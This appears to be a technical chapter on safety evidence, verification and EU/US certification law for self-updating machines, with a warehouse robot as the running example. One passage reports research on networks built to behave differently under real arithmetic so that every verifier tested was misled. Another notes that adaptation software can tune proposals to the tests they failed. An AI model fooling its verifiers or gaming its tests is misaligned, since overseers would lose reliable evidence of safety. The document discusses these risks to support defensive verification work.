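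Each piece of evidence applies to one version of a component under certain conditions, so a change to the component or the conditions can make the evidence obsolete. When contractors resurfaced the warehouse floor, the old braking tests no longer applied, even though the software had not changed. The perception model's tests still applied because the pallets looked the same. After installing a new braking controller, engineers also have to repeat the braking tests but not the perception tests.

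### How many successful runs are enough

Suppose a controller fails on a fraction p of runs and the runs are independent. The chance that n runs all succeed is (1 − p)ⁿ. If the engineers see no failures, they can rule out, with 95% confidence, any failure rate for which this chance is below 5%. The highest rate they can't rule out is given by

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, so p ≈ ln(20)/n ≈ 3/n.

Showing that the failure rate is below 1 in 10,000 takes about 30,000 runs without a failure. If one run fails, engineers need about 47,000 runs in total to reach the same conclusion.

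A robot that brakes 200 times a day needs 150 days to make 30,000 stops. A hundred robots with the same controller on the same kind of floor need a day and a half. A simulator is faster still, but the resulting bound applies to the failure rate in the simulation. In every case, the bound applies only to the mix of conditions tested, so 30,000 stops in an empty aisle are weak evidence about braking in a crowded one.

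An update resets the count to zero for any failure it could affect, but recordings can replace some of the repeat testing. A new perception model can classify 30,000 stored, labelled images in under an hour. A controller is harder to test this way because its commands change what happens next. An old run still counts if the new controller would have given the same commands throughout, since the run would then have gone the same way. If this is true of 27,000 of the 30,000 recorded runs, engineers need to repeat only the other 3,000 situations. This method works only if the floor is unchanged, so it doesn't help on the new coating.

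The same arithmetic applies to operating history. Suppose a robot has made 100,000 deliveries without a collision, 10,000 under each of ten successive controllers. The current controller's record is evidence only for a collision rate below about 3 in 10,000. Combining all ten records would lower that bound to about 3 in 100,000, but only by assuming that the controllers were equally safe, which is what the engineers want to find out.

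A recorded failure stays useful longer than a recorded success because it identifies a situation where engineers should test every later version. The freeway closures that Waymo's cars entered in the spring were still good test cases for the June software, but uneventful driving under the earlier software was weaker evidence about the new version.

### An error budget for repeated updates

A test at 95% confidence passes a change whose failure rate is exactly at the limit 5% of the time. If a robot proposes 20 independent changes that each have this chance of passing, the probability that at least one gets in is

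1 − 0.95²⁰ ≈ 0.64.

This calculation applies to borderline changes, whose failure rate is close to the limit. A controller that fails on average once in 1,000 runs has almost no chance of completing 30,000 runs without a failure. If the tests cover the relevant conditions, the changes that wrongly pass repeated testing are therefore mostly only slightly worse than the limit.

Engineers can keep the total risk below a fixed level, α, by making the test stricter each time. They allow a harmful change a chance of at most

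α_k = 6α / (π²k²)

of passing as the k-th update. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … equals π²/6, so these allowances add up to α however many updates there are. The probability that at least one harmful change passes is never more than the sum of the separate probabilities, so it is at most α even if the tests are not independent of one another.

The cost is more data. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the k-th update needs about 10,000 × ln(1/α_k) runs without a failure. With α = 5%, this gives:

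| Update | Allowed chance that a harmful change passes | Runs needed without a failure |
|---|---|---|
| 1st | 3.0% | 35,000 |
| 2nd | 0.76% | 49,000 |
| 10th | 0.030% | 81,000 |
| 20th | 0.0076% | 95,000 |
| 100th | 0.00030% | 127,000 |

The number of runs per update grows slowly, but 20 updates still need about 1.5 million runs in total, compared with 600,000 if each test allows 5%. If engineers know in advance that there will be exactly 20 updates, they can allow 0.25% for each, which takes 1.2 million runs.

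Stricter tests also reject more good changes. A controller that fails once in 100,000 runs is ten times better than required, but it has a 26% chance of failing at least once in 30,000 runs and a 61% chance in 95,000. The engineers could permit a few failures but would then need more runs.

Rejected proposals also count against the budget, because each was another chance for a harmful change to pass. The engineers also need new runs for each proposal, because adaptation software with access to the runs its last proposal failed on can tune the next one to those particular runs, and the calculation then no longer holds.

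The simplest solution is to reduce the number of separate approvals needed. If engineers tested the braking controller over its whole permitted friction range before delivery, a later adjustment within that range is not a new proposal and needs no further allowance for the controller itself. They still have to make sure the robot measures friction correctly.

### Reusing a proof after the weights change

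Tests cover only the runs that somebody made, whereas a proof can cover infinitely many inputs. In neural network verification, engineers specify a set of inputs and a set of acceptable outputs, and a program tries to prove that every one of those inputs produces an acceptable output. For the warehouse robot's turning controller, the inputs could be every combination of a speed up to 2 metres per second and a distance to an obstacle below 1.4 metres, and the acceptable outputs could be all commands that apply the brakes.

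Many verifiers calculate, layer by layer, a range for each neuron that contains every value it can produce. These ranges are usually wider than the true ones. If the final range includes unacceptable outputs, the verifier splits the problem into smaller cases and recalculates the ranges, a procedure called *branch and bound*.

*Continuous Safety Verification of Neural Networks* (Cheng and Yan, 2020) gives conditions under which an old safety proof still holds after further training has changed the weights slightly. The old proof supplies a set of possible values for each layer, and the last set lies within the acceptable outputs. If every new layer maps the old set before it into the old set after it, the new network has the same safety property. Engineers can check all the layers in parallel, since each check involves only one layer.

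A small network adapted from their paper shows how this works. It has two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between −1 and 1, and four neurons:

n₁ = ReLU(x₁ − 2x₂)
n₂ = ReLU(x₂ − 2x₁)
n₃ = ReLU(x₁ − x₂)
n₄ = ReLU(2n₁ + 2n₂ − n₃).

ReLU replaces negative numbers with zero. Both n₁ and n₂ can reach 3, so a simple range calculation gives n₄ a maximum of 2 × 3 + 2 × 3 = 12. Suppose the rest of the old proof works for any n₄ between 0 and 12. If retraining then changes the weight on n₁ from 2 to 2.1, the calculated maximum rises to 12.3, which the old proof doesn't cover.

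However, n₁ is 3 only when x₁ = 1 and x₂ = −1, and n₂ is then zero. An exact calculation over both layers shows that n₄ is at most 6, so the rest of the old proof still applies. When such a check fails, the engineers can calculate a larger set and propagate it through the later layers until it fits inside one of the old sets. If it never does, they have to verify the whole network again.

Cheng and Yan tested the method on a one-tenth-scale car with a network that chose the next point to steer towards. They fine-tuned the network repeatedly, and each new check took 4% to 38% as long as the original proof. When the car encountered images outside the range covered by the proof, they widened the range, and checking the wider range took at most about 5% as long as the original proof.

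The proofs covered only the last layers of the network. They left out the convolutional layers, which process the image first and whose weights stayed fixed during fine-tuning. The researchers defined the input set for the proofs by recording the values that the convolutional layers produced on the track and adding a margin. The proofs therefore hold only for that range of values, and an unfamiliar image may produce values outside it.

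*Incremental Verification of Neural Networks* (Ugare, Banerjee and colleagues, 2023) presents IVAN, a program that reuses the search for a proof instead of its result. IVAN keeps the tree of cases from the old branch-and-bound search, removes splits that helped little, and proves the property again for the new weights. In the paper's illustration, IVAN calculates bounds for three cases, while a search from scratch calculates them for nine. IVAN was 2.4 times as fast as existing methods on average for image classifiers and 3.8 times as fast for networks that advise aircraft on avoiding collisions. Because IVAN checks every final case with the new weights, a poor starting tree slows the search but does not make the proof wrong.

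*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) describes another way to save work, in which a verifier records combinations of branching choices that it has proved impossible. A combination that is impossible with the old weights may be possible with new ones, so engineers can't simply transfer the record to a retrained network.

Faster proofs don't help when the property being proved is out of date. A proof that the controller brakes whenever an obstacle is within 0.34 m might carry over easily to a new network, but it would be useless on the new floor.

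### Keeping updates within a proved region

Engineers can also calculate in advance how much the weights can safely change. *Provably Safe Model Updates* (Elmecker-Plakolm, Fasterling et al., 2025) finds a range for each weight such that the network meets a requirement as long as every weight stays within its range. If a weight of 0.50 has a range of 0.47 to 0.53 and training would raise it to 0.56, the method sets it to 0.53. The guarantee holds even if the training data are poisoned, though poisoned data can still cause harm that the requirement doesn't cover.

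The requirement is usually an average, such as a maximum error rate on the old task, which the engineers can estimate only from a sample. The worst error rate on N held-out examples must therefore be below the permitted rate by at least

√(ln(1/β) / (2N)),

where β is the accepted chance of a wrong conclusion. With β = 5%, the margin is 3.9 percentage points for 1,000 examples and 0.7 for 30,000, and halving it takes four times as many examples. This is workable for an accuracy target but not for rare failures. Showing an error rate below 1 in 10,000 with this formula would take about 150 million examples without an error, compared with 30,000 by the direct count above.

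*SafeAdapt* (Anisimov, Belardinelli and Wicker, 2026) applied the method to policies. In one test, an agent learned to cross a frozen lake on a 4 × 4 grid without falling into a hole, then learned a second lake with the holes in different places. After ordinary retraining, only 10% of its trips across the first lake were safe. A penalty for changing important weights raised this to 60%, and SafeAdapt raised it to 100%. With all three methods, the agent always succeeded on the second lake. On a larger grid, SafeAdapt did slightly worse than the others on the new layout because its agent had less freedom to change.

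The guarantee covers only the old task. If the warehouse robot used this method, its new controller would remain safe on the old floor but could still run into pallets on the new one. The method also needs a complete list of the states in which some action is unsafe, which is easy to produce for a grid but not for a robot in a building.

The calculated bounds also get looser with every layer in a deep network, so the early layers may have almost no room to change. In a test with an 18-layer image network, Elmecker-Plakolm and colleagues retrained only the last layer after the first task.

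### From a proved component to a safe system

The annual competition for neural network verifiers shows how large a network current tools can handle. In *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) report that the winning tool settled 3,164 of the 3,373 problems in the main track, either by proving that the network had the required property or by finding a counterexample. The networks varied greatly in size, as did the properties.

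| Type of network | Parameters | Inputs covered |
|---|---|---|
| Large image classifier | 138 million | One photograph with changes to anything from one pixel to all of them |
| Vision transformer | 68,000–76,000 | One small image with a change of up to 1/255 in each pixel |
| Safety certificate for a control system | 1,000–4,000 | Every state within set limits, for systems with two to six state variables |

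The third type is closest to what a robot's safety case needs because it covers the system's movement as well as the network. But the networks involved are tiny, while vision-language-action models have billions of parameters. Proofs can also take too long for networks of moderate size. On six image classifiers that researchers had trained to be easier to verify, the winning tool failed to finish 5% of 60,000 proofs within 1,000 seconds each. For the hardest network, it failed to finish 14%.

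Verifiers can also be wrong. Eight of the 13 tools gave at least one incorrect answer or failed to supply a valid counterexample, although the winner did so only once. The runner-up, which its developers wrote in two months with Anthropic's Claude Code, settled 3,108 problems without such an error. Ladner and colleagues hope to eventually require proofs that a separate program can check. Such proofs would be particularly useful for a robot that updates itself, because its engineers would have to trust only the checking program.

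Even a correct proof about one component doesn't cover the rest of the system. Suppose the engineers prove that the turning controller brakes whenever its distance input is below 1.1 m. The robot can still hit a pallet if the floor is so slippery that the robot needs more than 1.1 m to stop, or if a faulty laser measures 2 m when the pallet is 1 m away. Neither failure contradicts the proof. To prove that the robot stops in time, the engineers also need a model of the laser, the brakes and the floor, and a change in any of these can invalidate this second proof even if the network stays the same.

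Evidence of safety also depends on the computer that runs the network. Verifiers generally bound the output that a network would have in exact arithmetic, but a real processor rounds its results, and the order of operations affects the rounding. In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect such details and change their behaviour in response, which misled every verifier they tested. The networks were designed to deceive, so the experiment doesn't show how often rounding causes trouble by accident. Engineers should still treat a new processor or mathematics library as a change to the component, even if every weight is the same.

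### Testing an old model against a new site

A proof about a system depends on a model of its surroundings, so engineers need to know whether that model still fits. In *Towards Unified Probabilistic Verification and Validation of Vision-Based Autonomy*, Peper, Miao and colleagues (2025) use new data to calculate the probability that it does. They study systems that estimate their own state or a target's position from sensor readings such as camera images.

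The method first divides the possible states into tiles and measures how often the estimate is wrong by various amounts in each tile. It then gives each size of error a range that is likely to contain its true probability. A model checker uses the worst probabilities within these ranges to calculate the lowest chance that the system completes its task safely.

In a new environment, they collect more estimates and use Bayes' theorem to calculate, for each tile, the probability that the new error rates lie within the old ranges. The same calculation works for the warehouse robot's stops. Suppose the old data put the share of unusually long stops in one aisle between 0 and 10%, and the engineers consider every share equally likely before seeing new data. The probability that the true share is still within that range is 93% if 1 of 40 new stops is long, and 0.2% if 10 are.

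In the main case study, a simulated agent had to get within 2 units of a target without hitting a barrier. The model checker guaranteed that the agent would succeed in at least 58% of runs. Peper and colleagues tested the model in four familiar environments and ten in which a bias shifted the agent's estimates.

| Environment | Shift in the estimates | Actual success rate | Confidence that the old model fits |
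|---|---|---|---|
| Familiar (4 tests) | 0 | 100% | 0.65–0.78 |
| Shifted (10 tests) | 2.45–3.00 | 2.5–50.5% | 0.00 |

The method separated the two groups perfectly, but the shifts were large relative to the target's radius of 2 units. Peper and colleagues left out smaller shifts, the cases where engineers would most need help, because they could not tell for certain whether the old model still applied.

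The reported confidence is also weaker than it appears because it is the median over all tiles, and up to half of them may have lower confidence. Even if each of the case study's 576 tiles independently had a 99% chance of fitting, the chance that all of them fit would be only 0.3%. Peper and colleagues preferred the median to the minimum because a tile with few data points has low confidence even when nothing has changed. They suggest focusing future checks on the states that matter most to the safety calculation.

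Peper and colleagues also studied a simulated car that had to build up speed to climb a hill and estimated its position from noisy images. The model checker guaranteed success in 99.9% of runs from some favourable starting points. They checked this model only against new images with the same amount of noise.

The method can also show whether a proof still holds with a new perception model, since the calculation depends on the errors in the estimates and not on their cause. A new controller requires a new model of the system because it changes how the system moves from one state to the next. In either case, engineers have to measure the robot's actual position or stopping distance at the new site for comparison.

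### Improvement in every plausible model

When several models fit the data, safe policy improvement requires a new policy to do at least as well as the old one in all of them. This lets engineers build on evidence about the old policy. If the slow mode is known to be safe, a controller that does at least as well in every plausible model should be acceptable too.

Suppose the robot's measurements put the friction coefficient between 0.18 and 0.22. A controller that allows 1.1 m to stop from 2 m/s works for most of this range, but at 0.18 the robot needs 1.13 m, so the method rejects it. If further measurements narrow the range to 0.19–0.21, the robot needs at most 1.07 m and the same controller passes. Halving the range takes about four times as many measured stops if the measurement errors are independent.

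The baseline matters as much as the data. Almost any change would improve on the robot's original controller, so the engineers should compare any new controller with the slow mode instead.

An update can also raise the expected reward while making the system less safe. Suppose each delivery adds 1 point and each collision subtracts 100. The old controller makes 10,000 deliveries with one collision, for a total of 9,900 points. In the same time, a faster controller makes 11,000 deliveries with five collisions, for 10,500 points. Safe policy improvement would accept the faster controller if it had a similar advantage in every model. The engineers therefore need a separate condition that the collision rate must not rise in any model.

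Delgrange proposes continuing this kind of check while the robot operates. A verifier would keep recalculating the confidence that the robot meets its specification. If traffic in the warehouse changed and the safety margin shrank, the verifier could reject risky updates and direct the robot to collect more data.

### Resetting the detector

A safety case also relies on detectors to flag conditions that the other evidence doesn't cover, and an update can invalidate their calibration. Retraining the perception model changes its features and logits, so a threshold that used to pass 95% of familiar images might now pass 80% or 99.9%. Engineers can set a new threshold by running stored familiar images through the new model, if neither the old nor the new model trained on them.

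The monitor for stopping distances needs data from new stops, because an updated controller may predict different distances. At 200 stops a day, a reference set of 1,000 takes five days to collect, and the robot should work under tighter limits until the set is complete. Somebody also has to confirm that the robot is braking properly during those days, or the monitor will treat a fault introduced by the update as normal.

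Each reset also increases the overall chance of a false alarm. A test martingale with a 1% chance of ever raising a false alarm restarts with a wealth of 1 and a new 1% chance, so after 20 resets the overall chance can reach about 18%. The engineers can allow each new test a smaller chance of a false alarm, using the same formula as for updates, but later tests then need more evidence to raise an alarm.

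Restarting a test after each update can also prevent a justified alarm. The cautious test described earlier took 13 long slides in a row to raise an alarm. If the robot updated its controller after every ten stops and restarted the test each time, the alarm would never go off.

Slow decline is harder to notice. Suppose worn tyres make the robot's stopping distance on the new floor 3% longer each month, starting from 1.02 m. The monitor raises an alarm if stops become 10% longer than those in its reference set, but the robot collects a new reference set every month, so the monthly increase never triggers the alarm. After 11 months, the robot needs 1.41 m to stop, but its controller allows only 1.4 m, so it can no longer stop in time. If the engineers had also set a limit of 1.2 m that no update could change, the alarm would have gone off after six months.

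## Who may approve an update: certification and law

In many industries, the law requires someone to approve an updated machine as safe enough before it is used. This approval comes from a public authority, an independent test body or, for less dangerous products, the manufacturer in a formal declaration. An approval covers the version examined, so regulators need rules for later changes. As of December 2026, some regulators approve a range of future changes in advance, while others expect a model to stop learning before anyone uses it.

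### Approving changes in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) lets medical device manufacturers submit a *predetermined change control plan* with their application for a device. They can then make the changes in the plan without a new application, as Ropes & Gray's *FDA Finalizes Guidance on Predetermined Change Control Plans for AI-Enabled Device* (2024) explains. The current version of the guidance, FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), recommends that a plan describe the intended changes, the methods for developing, validating and installing them, and their likely impact.

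The FDA does not regulate warehouse robots, but its criteria are a useful test of which updates anyone could approve in advance. The friction adjustment would pass easily because the manufacturer can state that the value may move between 0.1 and 0.6, that the robot calculates it from hard stops, and that the controller has passed its tests across the whole range. The impact assessment would have to cover the case where a faulty sensor makes the floor seem to have more grip than it does.

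A turning controller that the robot trains on site is a harder case because nobody can list its weights in advance. The manufacturer could still specify its inputs and outputs, the simulator, the training procedure, the range of floors and the tests it must pass. Approving the plan would then mean approving a procedure and limits on its result. This could work if the tests were good enough to catch a bad controller without help from the manufacturer's staff, which is hard to achieve when the simulator may be wrong about the floor in the same way as the robot.

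A component with a new purpose would not fit. Suppose the robot finds an aisle blocked and writes a program to push pallets aside. If the manufacturer never thought of this, it could not have described the change, chosen tests for it or assessed what would happen if a pallet fell over.

The European Union's AI Act has a similar rule for AI systems it classes as high-risk, such as those that rank job applicants. *Article 43*, as published by the European Commission, requires a new assessment of such a system after a "substantial modification". For systems that continue to learn, Article 43(4) exempts changes to the system and its performance that the provider determined at the first assessment and recorded in the technical documentation. That documentation must describe the changes in detail, along with the technical measures that keep the system compliant.

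The rule covers performance as well as the system, so a provider who writes only that the system "will learn from local data" has probably not determined enough. The provider would have a much stronger case if they also specified the kind of data, the parts that may change and the permitted range of error rates.

The rule has had little practical effect so far. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the requirements that these assessments check. The requirements will apply from 2 December 2027 to listed uses such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in certain regulated products.

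### Changes that a plan covers badly

*Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* (2026), from CERRE, a Brussels research centre whose members include Apple and Microsoft, examines borderline cases. In one, a retailer regularly retrains its recruitment software on the latest twelve months of applications. The code and the kind of data stay the same, but accuracy may shift between demographic groups. Whether this is a substantial modification depends largely on what the provider planned for at the first assessment.

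Providers can therefore choose to pay more for a broad first assessment that allows for later changes. If they choose a narrower one, whoever makes the next change, possibly a customer, has to handle the reassessment.

CERRE's hospital example is more troubling for anyone who approves components separately. One system estimates each patient's risk before surgery, and a second uses that estimate to set the sensitivity of its alarms on the ward. The first system's provider recalibrates it under an approved plan, which makes it more accurate for elderly patients. The second system has not changed, but the distribution of scores it receives now differs from the one its developers tested it on.

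Suppose the second system uses more sensitive alarms for patients with a risk above 25%. If the recalibration lowers a patient's score from 30% to 20%, that patient's alarm becomes less sensitive. Even if 20% is the better estimate, nobody has tested whether 25% is still the right cut-off. The risk from the whole chain has changed, even though there may have been no substantial modification to any single system. A change control plan for one component should list the other components that use its output and require testing them too.

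### Special assessment of self-changing safety functions

In the European Union, machinery law matters more than the AI Act for the warehouse robot. The Machinery Regulation, *Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* (2023), will replace the current law, Directive 2006/42/EC, on 20 January 2027.

The directive's text does not support a ban on all robots with a learned element in their control systems, although Larsen and colleagues claim that one of its requirements makes using any such robot illegal. They cite a European Parliament briefing, not a particular provision. The directive does not mention machine learning, and the closest provision, in section 1.2.1 of Annex I, says that a machine's parameters must not change in an uncontrolled way where this may lead to a hazardous situation. A trained network whose weights stay fixed does not break that rule, and a network that keeps learning breaks it only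 if the changes are uncontrolled and potentially dangerous.

The claim is more plausible as a description of practice. The same section requires that errors in the control system's logic not lead to hazardous situations, and a manufacturer may find this very hard to show for a neural network. Better verification could solve that problem, whereas a ban would apply however good the evidence was.

The new regulation requires special assessment of safety components that use machine learning, have "fully or partially self-evolving behaviour" and serve for "ensuring safety functions", and of such systems built into a machine. The manufacturer must involve a *notified body*, an independent organisation that a member state has authorised to assess products. The notified body can examine a sample machine, approve the manufacturer's quality system, or examine each machine individually. Individual examination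 seems best suited to robots that have each adapted to a different floor, but its result could be out of date as soon as a robot learns again.

Article 3 of the regulation defines 38 terms but does not define "self-evolving behaviour". Cristal Standards (2025) reports considerable debate about the term's meaning and argues that it covers more than many engineers would assume. "Evolving" ordinarily suggests a system that changes during use, but a broader reading could include a person detector that learned from data before delivery and has not changed since.

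The condition about safety functions gives engineers a reason to use a Simplex architecture. If a separate, fixed controller stops the robot before it can hit anyone, the learned turning controller may not be "ensuring" a safety function, so the special assessment may not apply to it. If the turning controller is the only protection against hitting people in a corner, the assessment probably does apply.

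Other requirements apply to all machines, whichever assessment they need. Machines and their operators must not be able to change settings or rules if the change could lead to a hazardous situation, even during a learning phase. The manufacturer's risk assessment must include foreseeable hazards from the machine's intended evolution. A self-evolving control system must keep the machine within its defined task and movement space, and people must be able to correct the machine at any time to keep it safe.

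These rules restrict the effect of a change instead of the method that produced it. The warehouse robot could lower its friction value by itself, because it would then only brake earlier. Raising the value from 0.2 to 0.6 on the new floor would cause collisions, so the design would have to prevent it. The word "could" in the rules causes difficulty, because almost any new braking controller could be dangerous if it contained a mistake. On a strict reading, a robot would be allowed to install one only after showing that it was safe under all foreseeable conditions.

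### What the AI Act now leaves to machinery law

Until July 2026, the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems were also due to apply in full to AI in machinery. The Digital Omnibus removed most of them for machines, including Article 43. Instead, the European Commission must add corresponding requirements to the Machinery Regulation, to apply by 2 August 2028. *Machinery Regulation 2023/1230* (2026), by the French occupational risk organisation EUROGIP, notes that the level of protection will depend on how the Commission writes these requirements.

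The Omnibus lists the parts of the AI Act that the new requirements must reflect, such as those on risk management, human oversight and monitoring after sale. Article 43, which contains the exemption for planned learning, is not on the list, so a robot manufacturer can't count on an exact equivalent. The Machinery Regulation has something close, because its definition of a substantial modification excludes changes that the manufacturer foresaw or planned.

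### Fixing the model before approval

Aviation regulators have been more cautious. In 2024, the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) published guidance on machine learning that covers models whose training ends before approval and whose parameters then stay fixed, or *frozen*, but not models that keep learning in operation. The guidance is not law, but a company that wanted to certify an aircraft system that learns in flight would have no agreed method for showing that the system was safe.

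The Digital Omnibus did not change this approach. *What the Omnibus changed outside the AI Act* reproduces its amendments to seven articles of the civil aviation regulation. The amendments oblige the Commission to take the AI Act's requirements for high-risk systems into account when it writes certain aviation rules, but leave certification with the existing authorities.

A frozen model can still be improved. Operators can record data in flight, and the manufacturer can decide what to learn from it, train a new version on the ground, and apply for that version's approval.

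A frozen model can also respond to new conditions if its designers made the relevant quantity an input. Suppose the warehouse robot's turning controller receives friction and speed as inputs, and its training covered floors with friction values from 0.1 to 0.6. When the robot measures 0.2 on the new coating, the controller makes it turn more slowly, although the controller's weights have not changed. Engineers can test this behaviour before delivery. It works only for quantities they anticipated, and it shifts much of the risk to the measurement, which still needs to be checked.

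### Keeping track of software versions

Vehicle regulators have concentrated on knowing which software is in each car. United Nations Regulation No. 156, which the European Union, Japan and others apply, requires manufacturers to have an audited system for managing software updates. Before each update, the manufacturer must assess whether it affects anything the vehicle's approval covers. If it does, the manufacturer must go back to the approval authority before installing it. An identification number links the relevant software to its approval.

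The regulation also requires that a vehicle be able to return to the previous version or enter a safe state if an over-the-air update fails or stops halfway. Regulation No. 157, which covers cars that keep their lane without the driver's control, requires that authorities be able to identify the software version.

This arrangement works well for a manufacturer that sends the same update to every car, but much less well for cars that retrain themselves. If each of 1,000 cars changed its own weights every night, there would be 365,000 versions a year, and nobody could assess each one separately. The manufacturer would instead have to get approval for the learning procedure and its limits, which would amount to a change control plan.

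The United States does not take part in this approval system. Manufacturers there certify their own vehicles, so Waymo needed no federal approval before it installed its recall software, and regulators judged the result afterwards.

The Machinery Regulation requires similar record-keeping alongside its restrictions on learning. A machine must be able to identify the software it needs for safe operation and collect evidence of any change to that software. Logs of safety software versions must remain available for five years. For self-evolving systems, data on safety-related decisions made by software must remain available for one year. These records would help an investigator find out which controller was running when a robot hit someone, but they would not prevent the collision.

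### Strict limits and their cost

The main argument for strict limits is that an update invalidates much of the evidence behind an approval, and the robot's own tests may not replace that evidence. An independent assessor is more likely to question the friction estimate or ask for a test in another aisle. Strict limits also make it harder for an attacker to cause a dangerous change by feeding the robot false measurements.

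However, the floor can change even if the software doesn't. The original controller could keep its full approval and still drive into pallets after the contractors have left. A rule that only prevented updates would keep that approval valid, in a sense, while the machine became more dangerous.

For the warehouse robot, the slow mode largely resolves this conflict. If a new controller takes 90 days to approve, the robot can drive at 1.15 m/s in the meantime. Its trips then take 73% longer, so it does about 52 days' worth of normal driving and loses 38. The lost work is expensive, but nobody is at greater risk. Larsen and colleagues consider such degraded operation insufficient and want robots to recover their performance without a full new certification. Their case is strongest for businesses that face frequent changes, since a warehouse that resurfaced a floor every three months might never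 leave the slow mode.

The argument for adaptation is also stronger for machines that can't stop safely. A damaged aircraft may have no slow mode that keeps it in the air, and its crew can't wait for an assessor. But an untested update is also most dangerous in such machines. Regulators could reasonably accept automatic changes in these cases if engineers had tested the whole range of changes beforehand, and refuse ones that the machine invents during the emergency. That would leave some situations without a remedy. Whether the limit is too strict depends partly on how often those situations occur, which the rules don't estimate.

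A sensible compromise for most machines is to approve in advance a wide range of cautious changes, such as braking earlier, and to require outside approval for changes that remove a restriction.

### Responsibility for a change the machine wrote

None of these laws treats the machine as the responsible party. Under the Machinery Regulation, a "natural or legal person" who carries out a substantial modification takes on the duties of a manufacturer, including a new conformity assessment, and a robot is not such a person. If the robot's manufacturer supplied the adaptation software and planned for the change, the change is not a substantial modification, and the manufacturer remains responsible for the machine's design.

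The answer is less clear if the warehouse buys an AI agent from another company and lets it rewrite the braking controller. The seller and the warehouse could each argue that the other carried out the modification. The regulation has no rule for a change that no person specifically chose.

Its definition of a substantial modification is also narrow. The change must create a new hazard or increase an existing risk, and must also require either new guards or protective devices that involve changing the safety control system, or extra measures for stability or mechanical strength. Suppose the agent makes the robot brake too late. The definition covers this change if the remedy is an extra sensor connected to the safety system, but may not if the remedy is to restore the old software, even though the robot was equally dangerous in both cases. A stricter test applies to importers and distributors,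 who take on a manufacturer's duties if they modify a product in a way that might affect its compliance.

Under the AI Act, a company that changes the purpose of an AI system so that it becomes high-risk takes over the provider's duties. CERRE points out that this rule fits badly when a general-purpose agent starts doing high-risk work that nobody assigned to it. For example, an AI office assistant helping the personnel department might begin to rank job applicants. CERRE asks for further guidance on who would then be responsible.

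The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, Directive (EU) 2024/2853, separately covers compensation for accidents caused by products placed on the market after 9 December 2026. It treats software as a product, and courts deciding whether a product was defective must consider the effect of its ability to keep learning after sale. Manufacturers can also be liable for defects that arise later from software or updates within their control. A manufacturer that supplied and controlled a robot's adaptation software would therefore be unlikely to escape liability by showing that the robot wrote the faulty controller itself.
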